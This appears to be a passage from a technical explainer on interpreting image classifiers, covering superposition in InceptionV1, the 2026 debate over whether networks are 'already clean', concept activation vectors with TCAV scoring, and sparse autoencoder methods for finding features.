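The last three rows of the table show how superposition complicates ablation, since removing a single channel cannot delete only the cat feature. Setting channel 1 to zero deletes the car feature and cuts the readings for cats and boats to 0.75. Setting channel 2 to zero leaves the car reading unchanged but makes cats and boats indistinguishable, because either one now produces a reading of 0.25 for both.

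Larger layers have room for more features. In a layer of 512 channels, two random directions have a dot product of about 1/√512 ≈ 0.04 in size, so one active feature barely disturbs the reading of another. But with 100 features active at once, the combined disturbance is typically about 0.44, nearly half the strength of a real signal. Superposition therefore works only if few of the stored features are active at the same time.

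The value of −0.5 in this example can't occur in InceptionV1, because its channels go through ReLU before reaching the next layer. But two such channels can still carry three features if a car is represented as (1, 0), a cat as (0, 1) and a boat as (1, 1). The next layer can compute "car" as channel 1 minus channel 2, "cat" as channel 2 minus channel 1, and "boat" as the sum of the two minus 1, applying ReLU to each result. This correctly detects each feature when it appears alone, but a car together with a cat gives (1, 1), which is detected as a boat. Channel 1 responds equally to cars and boats, so an investigator looking at its strongest images would call it polysemantic.

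### Mixing by accident

A channel can encode two features even when there are enough channels for each feature to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues call this *incidental polysemanticity* in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023). At the start of training, every feature has small random weights onto every channel. Some training conditions, such as a penalty on total activation, favour concentrating each feature in one channel. The channel with the largest initial weight for a feature then tends to become the one that encodes it, while the feature's other weights shrink. If two features happen to have their largest initial weights on the same channel, that channel can end up encoding both.

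It is easy to estimate how often this should happen. With n features and m channels, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1/m chance of starting out on the same channel. The expected number of shared pairs is therefore

n(n − 1) / 2m

With 100 features and 1,000 channels, about five pairs of features are expected to start out sharing a channel, even though at least 900 channels are unused. If both features in a pair push the channel in the same direction, each creates a false reading of the other, and training tends to separate them. If they push it in opposite directions, the false readings are negative and ReLU removes them, so the pair can keep sharing the channel. This leaves two or three pairs that still share a channel after training.

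The cause of the mixing affects how to train a more readable network. A wide enough layer should end the mixing if it comes from a shortage of channels. If it comes from accidents, doubling the number of channels only halves the expected number of collisions, and changing the initial weights or the penalty might work better. Accidental pairs should also differ from one training run to the next. Superposition favors combining features that rarely appear together, so some kinds of pair should recur.

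### Cats, cars and the letter V

Both explanations assume that the features sharing a channel are unrelated. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata rejected that assumption for most of the channels that had seemed polysemantic. Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In* and now works at the AI company Goodfire, presents his view as a working hypothesis. He argues that researchers, himself included, misread both of the famous InceptionV1 examples, and that most of what looked like arbitrary packing was ordinary generalisation. If he is right, researchers could study a network's own channels without first training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to untangle them.

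His new label for channel 55 is a V shape. DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, describes the target as a sharp shape that opens outwards. Fox faces, rising flames and jets of water also activate the channel, while soft, round shapes suppress it.

Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, another Chinese report, attributes the cats in the earlier pictures to how feature visualization works. The optimiser adds anything that raises the activation, and ImageNet contains so many pictures of cats and dogs that whiskers and fur can appear in an image whose essential part is the V, leading people to see an animal. Cammarata's team adjusted the regularisation so that synthetic images would activate the network along the same paths as real photographs, a property Geirhos and colleagues had found missing. The team also looked for whatever lowers the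 channel's value. The activation map can't show this, so an investigator has to use the values from before ReLU.

The V-shape label covers flames and water jets, which nobody would have predicted from "cats and cars". But the label is easy to satisfy, because photographs are full of angles and someone who looks at nine of them for long enough can usually find a shape they share. It therefore needs a test it could fail. An investigator could measure how strongly the channel responds to plain drawn V shapes of different sizes, then to cat faces and car fronts photographed from angles that hide the V. The furry legs in the original synthetic images also need an explanation, since they have no obvious V.

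### The circuit that seemed to hide a car

Researchers can test the superposition explanation of the second example by examining the network's weights, without interpreting any pictures. Suppose a car adds 0.5 to each of four dog channels, while a dog usually activates only one of them, at a strength of 1. A later channel that adds up all four and subtracts 1 will give 1 for the car and 0 for the dog. The network needs something like this later channel to recover a car feature stored this way.

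Cammarata reports that nothing uses the combination. He says this was the only such circuit he saw, and he knows of no second one that has been published.

In his new account, the supposed dog channels respond to pose. According to Leiphone, his team used AI agents to trace gradients through the circuit and ablate parts of it, and concluded that these channels detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. A car photographed from the front fits that description as well as a dog. Deeper layers then use this signal to recognize both cars and dogs. The synthetic images had shown dogs because the training set contains far more dogs than cars.

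The failure to find a later channel that recovers the car feature is better evidence than the new label, because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a picture. But a search for a single channel could miss the feature if it is recovered several layers later, or if several channels each recover part of it. Even if this circuit was misinterpreted, other features in the same network could be in superposition, though the case for superposition in InceptionV1 would then depend much more on analogy with small artificial networks, because this circuit was the main example in a real image classifier.

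Cammarata's general explanation for channels that seem polysemantic is *recursive generalization*. A channel first responds to one kind of input, then to similar inputs, then to inputs similar to those. Leiphone gives the example of a channel that starts with rapeseed flowers, extends to other yellow things, round things and dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually responds to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the channel polysemantic.

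If a chain of resemblances can connect a flower to a dog, a patient investigator could probably connect almost any two things, so this idea risks explaining too much. But it can be tested with snapshots of the network saved during training. The channel should respond to the intermediate cases before the distant ones, whereas two features that came together by accident at initialisation need not show any such sequence. Cammarata says he has now watched channels grow over training and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

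### Changing the architecture

The last block of InceptionV1 was reputed to be the least readable. Leiphone cites an old estimate that only about 5% of its channels could be read. Cammarata attributes this to problems in the architecture, which he thinks made the later layers overflow, and to weak tools that made those layers look even less readable.

There are good reasons to suspect that InceptionV1's architecture contributes to this. The network dates from 2014, before researchers adopted two techniques that make deep networks much easier to train: batch normalisation, which keeps activations within a steady range, and Adam, which chooses how far to move each weight. It also has no residual connections, so each block has to re-encode in its own channels anything that later blocks need.

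Cammarata trained a network of the same size on the same data but with newer components, and found that 99–100% of the channels in its last layer were easy to interpret. DeepTech identifies the newer design as ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022 with residual connections.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. One channel in a small network might cover cars in general, while a large network has separate channels for particular kinds of car. This is evidence against a simple version of the superposition hypothesis, which would predict the most arbitrary mixtures in the smallest networks, because they have the fewest channels to share among their features.

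However, networks of the same size can have different numbers of channels. A standard ConvNeXt block widens its input fourfold and then narrows it again, so it gets many channels from a given number of weights. Superposition would also predict that a network with more channels is easier to read. The 300-fold range only partly answers this objection, because the number of weights in a layer grows roughly with the square of its width. If depth stays the same, a 300-fold change in weights is only about a 17-fold change in channels per layer. Measuring how much of the improvement came from the design would require holding the number of channels fixed and changing the other components one at a time.

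Leiphone reports a harsher experiment on InceptionV1 itself, in which Cammarata cut block 3b from 480 channels to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual connections, so information can't bypass the narrow layer, and later blocks receive only 28 × 28 × 10 = 7,840 numbers per image instead of 376,320. The ten channels were readable, but each covered more than before. One channel for curves and rings replaced ten that had each responded to curves at a different angle, and two others covered circular shapes.

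So a severe shortage of channels does not always produce random mixtures. But giving a late block too few channels would be a harder test of superposition. Elhage and colleagues found superposition when features were rare, and block 3b is an early layer that deals with shapes such as curves, which are much more common in photographs than car fronts.

The interpretation of this result also depends on the squeezed network's accuracy. If accuracy fell sharply, the network may have lost the distinctions between angles. If it held up, later layers were probably recovering the angles from several of the ten channels together, or from neighbouring positions. Recovering them from several channels would be close to superposition, even though each channel has a sensible label on its own.

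Leiphone also reports that, surprisingly, the features sparse autoencoders produced responded several times more broadly than the network's own channels. The outlet suggests that the autoencoders may have created the features they seemed to uncover. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, however, Gorton found that sparse autoencoders revealed additional curve detectors in that network's early layers, filling gaps left by the individual channels. They also split some polysemantic channels into simpler parts.

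Both findings could be right, because the breadth of a dictionary's entries depends on the layer, the number of entries and how strongly training favours using few of them. A defender of channels could also argue that a curve between two known angles partly activates both existing detectors, so the "missing" detector is just a blend of them. If so, an investigator who reads one channel at a time will still overlook some curves that the network can distinguish.

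### Can a readable channel still be unexplained?

The essay drew enthusiasm and some sharp criticism. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field's progress. He estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the most advanced models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

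Potts's description seems unfair to the retraining experiments, which could easily have come out the other way. It is fairer to the broader claim that recursive generalization explains most apparent mixing in all kinds of networks. Hilton's figure is about how much anyone understands of the inner workings of the largest models, and it could be correct even if every channel in those models had a good label.

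Labelling every channel in InceptionV1's block outputs would produce 5,488 short descriptions for a network with about 6.8 million weights, or one description for roughly every 1,240 weights. We could know from a label that a channel detects V shapes without knowing how the earlier layers distinguish a V from a W, or how much the channel contributes to the score for "fox".

A label is more useful if it predicts responses to new inputs. Cammarata's team tested whether written explanations could do this for 200 randomly chosen neurons in language models. AI agents read the explanations and composed new examples that should activate the neuron, along with similar ones that should not. DeepTech reports that, among the explanations the team could evaluate, 76% of the examples that should have activated the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the others. The outlet notes that even a label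 that passes such a test may not cover everything the neuron does.

The three-feature example shows how a layer in superposition can appear to have one feature per channel. The images that activate channel 1 most strongly all show cars, and those that activate channel 2 most strongly all show cats. An investigator who looked only at these images would label one channel a car detector and the other a cat detector, and miss that the layer also records boats. Looking at what lowers each channel's activation, as Cammarata does, would reveal the boats in this case, but the investigator would still have to decide how weak a response to count. Cammarata acknowledges that his figures for the share of language-model neurons with one job depend on how one treats weak activations and what one regards as "one thing". The same choices could affect the 99–100% figure for the retrained image network.

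That figure shows that a convolutional network can do its job with channels that people find easy to label, but it doesn't make networks already in use any easier to understand. A hospital with a classifier from 2016 could train a replacement, but the replacement might rely on different features, so understanding it would not explain the old classifier's past decisions.

When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1's original architecture, its deep layers were still messy, but even the least readable channels he could find responded to sensibly related things. If this holds for most of its channels, networks with this older design are also coherent inside, just harder to follow. But the evidence comes from tracing individual channels, which is much less systematic than counting how many channels in a layer are readable.

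The evidence on newer networks conflicts. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested nine networks with human participants, including a ConvNeXt, and people predicted its responses no better than those of InceptionV1. But the two studies measured different things. Their participants saw a few images for each unit, while Cammarata's team had better visualizations and could trace a channel's connections. Running the two-photograph test on Cammarata's retrained networks, with the control condition that Colin and colleagues introduced, would help show whether people can predict the responses of channels they had no part in labelling.

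Follow-up work in November 2026 concerned language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) defended reading neurons directly, while *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that larger models need more neurons for each word or word fragment. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the running sum that residual connections carry from layer to layer, but not in the neurons. ConvNeXt carries a similar running sum, so even if the channels inside its blocks were readable, there could still be superposition in the sum passed between blocks.

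A coherent channel can be as awkward to edit as a mixed one. Suppose channel 55 really does detect V shapes. Setting it to zero to change how the network handles car fronts would also affect cats, foxes and flames, because they all activate it. Training produced a V-shape detector because it helped sort photographs into a thousand classes, and those classes don't indicate what an editor will later want to change. An editor who cares about cars can instead collect photographs with and without cars and look for a combination of channels that separates the two sets.

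## Finding a direction from labelled examples

A direction in one layer's activations is a combination of channels, and it can separate images with a feature from images without it. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) called a direction that does this a *concept activation vector*, or CAV. For one of their tests, 30 photographs of each concept from a search engine were enough.

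Kim and colleagues fit a linear classifier. It learns weights v and a bias b such that v · a + b is positive for images with wheels and negative for the rest, and the weights v are the CAV. The main alternative subtracts one average from another:

v = average of a (with wheels) − average of a (without wheels)

This version has nothing to tune. *ConEx* (2026), a method for drawing heatmaps of concepts, relies on it. The two ways of finding a direction can give very different results, and the direction that detects wheels best may be the wrong one for changing them.

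The classifier is a linear probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the term and found that classes became easier to separate with a linear classifier at each successive layer. Testing the probe on held-out images is essential, because in a layer with 512 channels a linear classifier can separate almost any 60 images perfectly, even with shuffled labels.

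High accuracy on those images shows that the feature can be decoded from this layer, but not that the network uses it. It also does not prove that this layer computes the feature. Joshi and colleagues point out that the layer may only pass on what an earlier one computed. Ranking new photographs by how well they match the vector is a quick way to check whether the classifier has learned something that merely accompanies the feature. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes with a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, so the vector probably reflected the suits in the example photographs.

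### Scoring the effect on a class

*Testing with CAVs*, or TCAV, measures how a class score changes along the direction. Take a photograph x of a zebra, with activations a at the chosen layer, and let h(a) be the "zebra" score before the softmax. The sensitivity to stripes is the slope of h in the direction v:

S(x) = lim [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v, as ε shrinks to 0

The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which this slope is positive:

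TCAV = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images)

A score of 0.9 means that a tiny step towards "striped" would raise the "zebra" score for 90% of the photographs. The 0.9 doesn't measure how much the "zebra" score would rise, because the formula counts only signs.

Two sets of random photographs also produce a CAV with a TCAV score, so a score can be meaningless. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues refit the classifier about 500 times, each time with a new batch of random photographs as the examples without stripes, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. This removed a misleading result in one layer of InceptionV1, where "dotted" had seemed important for zebras. Other researchers compare the scores with those of CAVs fitted to random images.

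The t-test is fairly easy to pass. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 over 500 runs is enough. The runs also all use the same pictures of stripes, so they can't show whether different pictures would have changed the result.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a case where they had a good idea of the right answer. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with captions, and varied how often the captions were wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it had relied on the picture. Every network relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers its reliance on the picture depended on how reliable the captions had been. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. When 50 people judged the same question from heatmaps of important pixels, they were right 52% of the time, about as often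 as by guessing.

Counting signs makes the score unreliable when a concept hardly matters. If the true sensitivity is zero, the estimate can be positive or negative depending on which photographs were used to compute the CAV. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proved that the variance of the vector shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of examples N grows, but Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, stress that this doesn't make the score stable. More examples bring the estimate closer to zero without changing the 50% chance that it is positive. All the images in a class share one CAV, so many of their signs can flip together.

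Their remedy replaces each yes-or-no vote with

Φ(S(x) / τ(x))

where τ(x) is the standard deviation of S(x) caused by the choice of examples, and Φ turns the ratio into a probability using the normal distribution. With τ = 0.2, a sensitivity of 0.1 counts as 0.69 of a vote and a sensitivity of 1 counts as almost a whole one. This helps, but only so far. For a concept with no effect, the new vote on a given image is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many examples there are. The old vote is always 0 or 1, so the variance drops from 1/4 to 1/12. After a mathematical analysis and tests on photographs of birds, Schnoor and colleagues also advise against the usual practice of splitting the examples into batches and averaging the scores of several CAVs. A single CAV fitted to all the examples is less noisy.

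### Which layer?

Simple features can usually be detected in earlier layers than complex ones. Kim and colleagues could detect colours accurately throughout a network, while accuracy for objects and people rose with depth. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that the right layer to use depends on the concept and the architecture.

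High accuracy is not enough to determine which layer to use, because several layers may all have high accuracy but give conflicting results about the concept's effect. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) detected stripes with over 96% accuracy in every layer they tested of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Results from one late layer suggested that stripes count in favour of "tiger" and "leopard", but results from earlier layers suggested that they make no difference. In a network trained on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, results from one layer suggested that crosses count in favour of "solid red squares", while results from the next layer suggested that they count against it.

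These contradictions have a mathematical explanation. Let f be the computation that turns one layer's activations into a later layer's. Two vectors v₁ and v₂ from these layers are equivalent only if, for every input,

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

A ReLU alone can violate this equation. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −2 leaves the output at 0. Nicolson and colleagues proved that the equation can hold everywhere only if f is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly with each step of v₁. There is no reason to expect a trained network to have this form. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) measured the mismatch between layers in another model and found that it was largest in the middle layers.

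To see how often the verdicts conflict, Nicolson and colleagues computed

consistency = |2(p − 0.5)|

where p is the fraction of layers whose TCAV score is above that of random CAVs. If six layers out of eight are above, the consistency is 0.5. The average was 0.868 for 16 concepts and six classes in the ResNet-50, and 0.841 for the synthetic pictures. That sounds reassuring, but 14% of the values for the ResNet-50 and 23% of those for the synthetic pictures were 0.5 or lower, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. An investigator who tests a single layer has no way to notice, so Nicolson and colleagues recommend fitting CAVs at several.

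### Positions and counterexamples

A convolutional layer produces a map for each channel, with one number at each position. Averaging each map gives one number per channel, and the resulting direction applies equally everywhere in the image. Kim and colleagues instead keep every position. For the 14×14 layer of InceptionV1 described earlier, this gives a vector of 100,352 entries instead of 512, and the direction has a separate set of weights for each position.

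The longer vector can encode where a feature is as well as what it is. Nicolson and colleagues showed this by fitting CAVs to pictures with stripes only on the left or only on the right. To see which positions mattered, they computed the length of the vector's 512 or so entries at each position. The lengths were large on the side where the examples had stripes and near zero on the other. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while those for the right often scored no differently from random CAVs.

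This is useful if location matters, as it would for a network that has to find a goal square, but it is a problem if the location is an accident of the example photographs. Nicolson and colleagues' vector for dark borders in pictures of skin, for example, mainly covered the top edge. Randomly flipping the example pictures improved accuracy, but the vector still covered the edges unevenly.

The counterexamples, images without the feature, matter just as much. If the examples of "striped" are close-ups of fabric and the counterexamples are ordinary snapshots, the vector may encode "close-up" as much as "striped". Kim and colleagues often used pictures of related concepts instead, such as dots and meshes, and *ConEx* takes its counterexamples from image regions that show other concepts. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, argue that researchers have largely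 overlooked how strongly a CAV can depend on the rather arbitrary choice of counterexamples, and that this dependence leaves the method open to attack.

Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, then looked in it for concepts that dermatologists use, with 70 images for each. Classifiers trained to separate these images from random pictures of skin lesions were only 50–65% accurate. Using pictures that experts had marked as lacking the concept raised accuracy to 60–75%, but the vector for regular blood vessels was now more similar to the one for irregular blood vessels than to any other. Both concepts had the same kind of counterexample, so each vector may have encoded little more than the presence of visible vessels.

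The TCAV scores showed no sign of a problem. They looked similar with either set of counterexamples, many agreed across layers, and the irregular features counted towards melanoma, as a doctor would expect. But Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful scores. When the underlying classifier is barely better than guessing, a plausible result is therefore weak evidence, even if it passes the significance test.

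### Detecting a feature and changing it

Suppose channel 1 responds to both wheels and asphalt, while channel 2 responds only to asphalt. If s is the amount of wheel in an image and d is the amount of asphalt, the activations are (s + d, d). Asphalt is a *distractor* here, something other than the feature that also affects the activations.

| Image | Wheel (s) | Asphalt (d) | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 1 − channel 2 |
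|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a road | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Car on grass | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty road | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Meadow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ideal classifier has weights (1, −1), because subtracting channel 2 removes the asphalt and leaves exactly s. But adding (1, −1) to the activations is a bad way to add a wheel. It raises channel 1 by 1 and lowers channel 2 by 1, so s goes up by 2 and d goes down by 1. The meadow would end up with twice the intended amount of wheel and a negative amount of asphalt. Halving the vector would add the right amount of wheel but still remove half a unit of asphalt.

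The difference of averages does better. The images with wheels average (1.5, 0.5) and the others average (0.5, 0.5), so their difference is (1, 0). Adding this vector raises s by 1 without changing d. But it is a poor detector because it gives the car on grass and the empty road the same value.

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) used the same kind of example to show that a linear model's weights don't point along the signal, because they mainly serve to cancel the distractor. TCAV has the same problem. Suppose the score for a class "road" is just channel 2, so wheels have no effect on it. The slope along the signal, (1, 0), is correctly 0, but the slope along the classifier's weights, (1, −1), is −1 for every image, so an investigator would conclude that wheels lower the "road" score.

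In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters in real networks. They call the classifier's weights a *filter* and the difference of averages a *pattern*. In one experiment they added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin cancer dataset. They took the difference in activations between copies of a picture with and without the timestamp as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG network, and on two other datasets with different features, patterns were closer to the true direction, but filters separated the images better.

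This comparison favours patterns because the true direction is itself a difference between activations. It is still the right standard for someone who wants to add or remove a feature, and other tests also support patterns. Pahde and colleagues made pictures of cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape. A network can only succeed by using that part, so its TCAV score should be far from 0.5. With patterns, the distance from 0.5 was the maximum possible in all three architectures they tried. Filters scored below the maximum in VGG and EfficientNet-B0 but reached it in ResNet-18. However, the distance is the same whether the score is above or below 0.5, so a vector pointing in exactly the wrong direction would also have reached the maximum.

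The choice between a filter and a pattern also affects repairs to a network, which a later section covers. Retraining the VGG network to ignore the timestamp raised its accuracy on timestamped pictures from 28% to 36% with a filter and to 69% with a pattern. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 82% to 80%. Pahde and colleagues still recommend filters when the only goal is to detect whether a concept is present.

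### Concepts that occur together

Patterns have a weakness too, because their accuracy depends on how balanced the example images are, and ordinary photographs are rarely balanced. In the table above, asphalt was equally common with and without wheels. Suppose instead that asphalt appears in three quarters of the images with wheels and one quarter of those without. The averages are then (1.75, 0.75) and (0.25, 0.25), and their difference is (1.5, 0.5). Adding that vector raises s by 1, as intended, but also adds half a unit of asphalt. The classifier (1, −1) still detects wheels perfectly.

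Correlations between concepts in the network's training data can also make their vectors similar. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of their synthetic shapes dataset. When every combination of colour and shape was equally likely, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When only triangles could be red, the two vectors became slightly similar, and when red and triangle always occurred together, they were nearly as similar as two vectors for the same concept. In the second network, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although the class was not defined by colour. That network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it was probably not relying on red.

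Mutually exclusive concepts cause a different problem. Each shape had only one colour, and the vector for "red" often pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green". Pushing activations towards "red" could therefore also suppress "blue", even if the editor didn't want that.

As Joshi and colleagues argue, no one can tell whether two concepts vary independently without observing one change while the other stays the same, so more photographs of the usual kind won't help. A researcher looking for wheels needs pictures of cars on grass and of roads without cars, and may have to make them by editing photographs.

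### How far along the direction?

TCAV measures the effect of an infinitely small step along a direction, but editing the activations requires a step of finite size. The size of the activations can affect which class the network predicts, not just how strongly it predicts it. In a network made only of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling, with no biases, doubling all of a layer's activations would double every class score and leave the predicted class unchanged. With biases, the predicted class can change. Suppose that later layers compute the "cougar" score as x and the "cheetah" score as ReLU(3x − 4), where x is the strength along some direction. At x = 1 the scores are 1 and 0, so the network predicts "cougar". At x = 3 they are 3 and 5, so it predicts "cheetah", although the direction is the same.

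*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) reports that InceptionV1 classified a photograph of a cougar as a cheetah when the photograph's activations were scaled up. The paper explains such changes by dividing the space of activations into regions, called polytopes, according to which ReLUs in the following layers are on. Within one polytope, the rest of the network is a linear function plus a constant, so a given step in the activations always has the same effect. Crossing a boundary switches a ReLU and changes the effect slightly, and crossing many boundaries can change it a lot.

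If this explains what directions mean, boundaries should be densest where the network's prediction changes. The evidence is mixed. Boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, in the trained network but not in an untrained one. But when Black and colleagues scaled activations down, they found a dense band of boundaries about halfway to zero, and when they scaled them up, the predicted class often changed where boundaries were sparse. The regions therefore seem to mark how far activations can be scaled down before their meaning changes, but not how far they can be scaled up.

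An editor can avoid the worst of this by measuring v · a for real photographs and keeping the edited value within that range. Black and colleagues also studied directions found by factorising a layer's activations into a small number of parts, without labelled examples. Most of these directions seemed to keep a single meaning across many regions.

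## Finding features without labels

A concept activation vector is useful only to someone who already has a concept in mind. An investigator who doesn't know what a network has learned can instead train a sparse autoencoder on its activations and inspect the resulting dictionary of features. This takes a large set of images but no labels, and the investigator names the entries afterwards.

### The sparse autoencoder

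At one position in a convolutional layer, the activations form a list x with one number per channel. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, converts x into m strengths:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the list from them:

x̂ = Dz + d₀

Each of the m columns of D is a dictionary entry. Training adjusts W, b, D and d₀ to minimise the average, over many images and positions, of

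‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the entries, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

A 14×14 layer with 512 channels produces 196 lists of 512 numbers for every image, one for each position. The same autoencoder processes each list separately, so every entry has its own activation map, but the autoencoder can't combine evidence from neighbouring positions.

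The penalty lets the method find more features than there are channels. In the earlier example, two channels encode a car as (1, 0), a cat as (0, 1) and a boat as (1, 1). A dictionary with entries for cars and cats can rebuild all three, but a boat needs both entries at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. An extra entry pointing along (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds the boat by itself at a strength of 1.41, so training favours adding it.

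This arithmetic assumes that every entry has length 1. Without a rule like this, the autoencoder could halve every strength and double every entry's length, which would halve the penalty without making anything sparser. The penalty also makes strengths too low. If a single entry would rebuild x perfectly at strength s, the loss (s − z)² + λz is lowest at z = s − λ/2. *TopK* autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths at each position.

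### Factorising a layer or splitting a channel

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), an older method, stacks the lists from many positions into a table A and finds two tables, Z (the strengths) and D (the entries), such that A ≈ ZD and neither contains a negative number. This suits channels that have gone through a ReLU, whose values are never negative. In the example above, two entries rebuild cars, cats and boats exactly, so a third entry for boats would not reduce plain NMF's error.

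Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) treat NMF, K-means clustering and sparse autoencoders in *Archetypal SAE* as the same reconstruction problem with different constraints. They compared autoencoders with two variants of NMF that accept negative activations, on three vision transformers and a ConvNeXt. For a given number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations more accurately. Autoencoders are also easier to train on large datasets, because the encoder computes the feature strengths in one step, whereas NMF has to solve for them.

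Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, keep the network's own channels and split the mixed ones. They assume that if a channel responds to two unrelated things, different channels in the layer below must be driving it in each case. For each of the 100 images that activate channel k most, they calculate how much every lower channel i contributes:

R(i) = a(i) · ∂a(k)/∂a(i)

Hamblin and colleagues used the same product to separate excitation from inhibition. K-means clustering then sorts the 100 lists of R values into two or more groups, and each group becomes a "virtual" channel. A new image goes to the group whose average R values are closest to its own.

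In the layer before a ResNet-50's classifier, PURE separated one channel's responses to badgers from its responses to ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. Only a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 channels looked clearly mixed. In three sizes of ResNet, PURE's groups were more visually consistent, as measured by CLIP, than groups produced by clustering the layer's activations. But CLIP is an imperfect measure. One channel seemed to respond to triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, and CLIP put the two in separate groups.

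The dispute over channel 55 of InceptionV1 is similar, and PURE offers a way to test it. If the same lower channels drive the responses to cat faces and car fronts, the V-shape label becomes more plausible. PURE's main limits are that someone has to choose the number of groups and that it uses only the images that activate the channel most strongly.

### The missing curve detectors

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1 that earlier researchers had studied channel by channel. In the two branched blocks, each autoencoder covered only one branch:

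| Layer | Channels covered | Entries per channel | Dictionary size |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 64 | 2 | 128 |
| Second convolution | 64 | 4 | 256 |
| Third convolution | 192 | 4 | 768 |
| Block 3a, 3×3 branch | 128 | 8 | 1,024 |
| Block 3b, 5×5 branch | 96 | 8 | 768 |

The training data came from ten positions in each ImageNet image. Most positions, such as those on plain backgrounds, produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations. Training ran for about 500 passes through the data.

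The curve detectors in block 3b are probably the best-studied channels in the network. Each responds to curves at a certain angle, but together they miss some angles. Gorton measured how both the channels and dictionary entries responded to synthetic curves of various angles and radii. Some entries closely matched the known detectors, and others responded to angles in the gaps. This is better evidence than a set of suggestive photographs, because the angle that produces the strongest response is measured, not interpreted. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues later found dictionary entries in the second layer of a vision transformer that together covered all angles.

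The dictionaries also separated several channels that had seemed mixed. One channel in the second convolution split into brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and more complex stripe patterns. A channel in block 3b that preferred boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one.

The most detailed case was a channel in block 3b that responded to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into three entries, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with larger λ. As λ rose, the double-curve entry weakened and the two single-curve entries strengthened. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that the features found depend on a setting the investigator chooses.

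Gorton presented these as examples and did not try to show systematically that they were typical, so the study can't settle whether dictionary entries are generally narrower than channels. Cammarata's team disputes that they are.

Gorton had trained on single branches partly in the belief that each feature would stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. A later experiment on all the branches of block 3b showed that this was often wrong. Even the most concentrated entry had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5×5 branch, and many entries seemed to be spread across several branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the main result holds, but a dictionary trained on one branch will miss features that span several. In preliminary runs on two deeper blocks, 4e and 5b, many features were also spread across branches.

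### Later work on ConvNeXt and ResNet

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applied the method to a ConvNeXt that sorts photographs of aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last stage produces 768 channels on a 7×7 grid, so each photograph gives 49 lists of 768 numbers. The dictionary had 8,192 entries and captured 99.78% of the variance in the activations.

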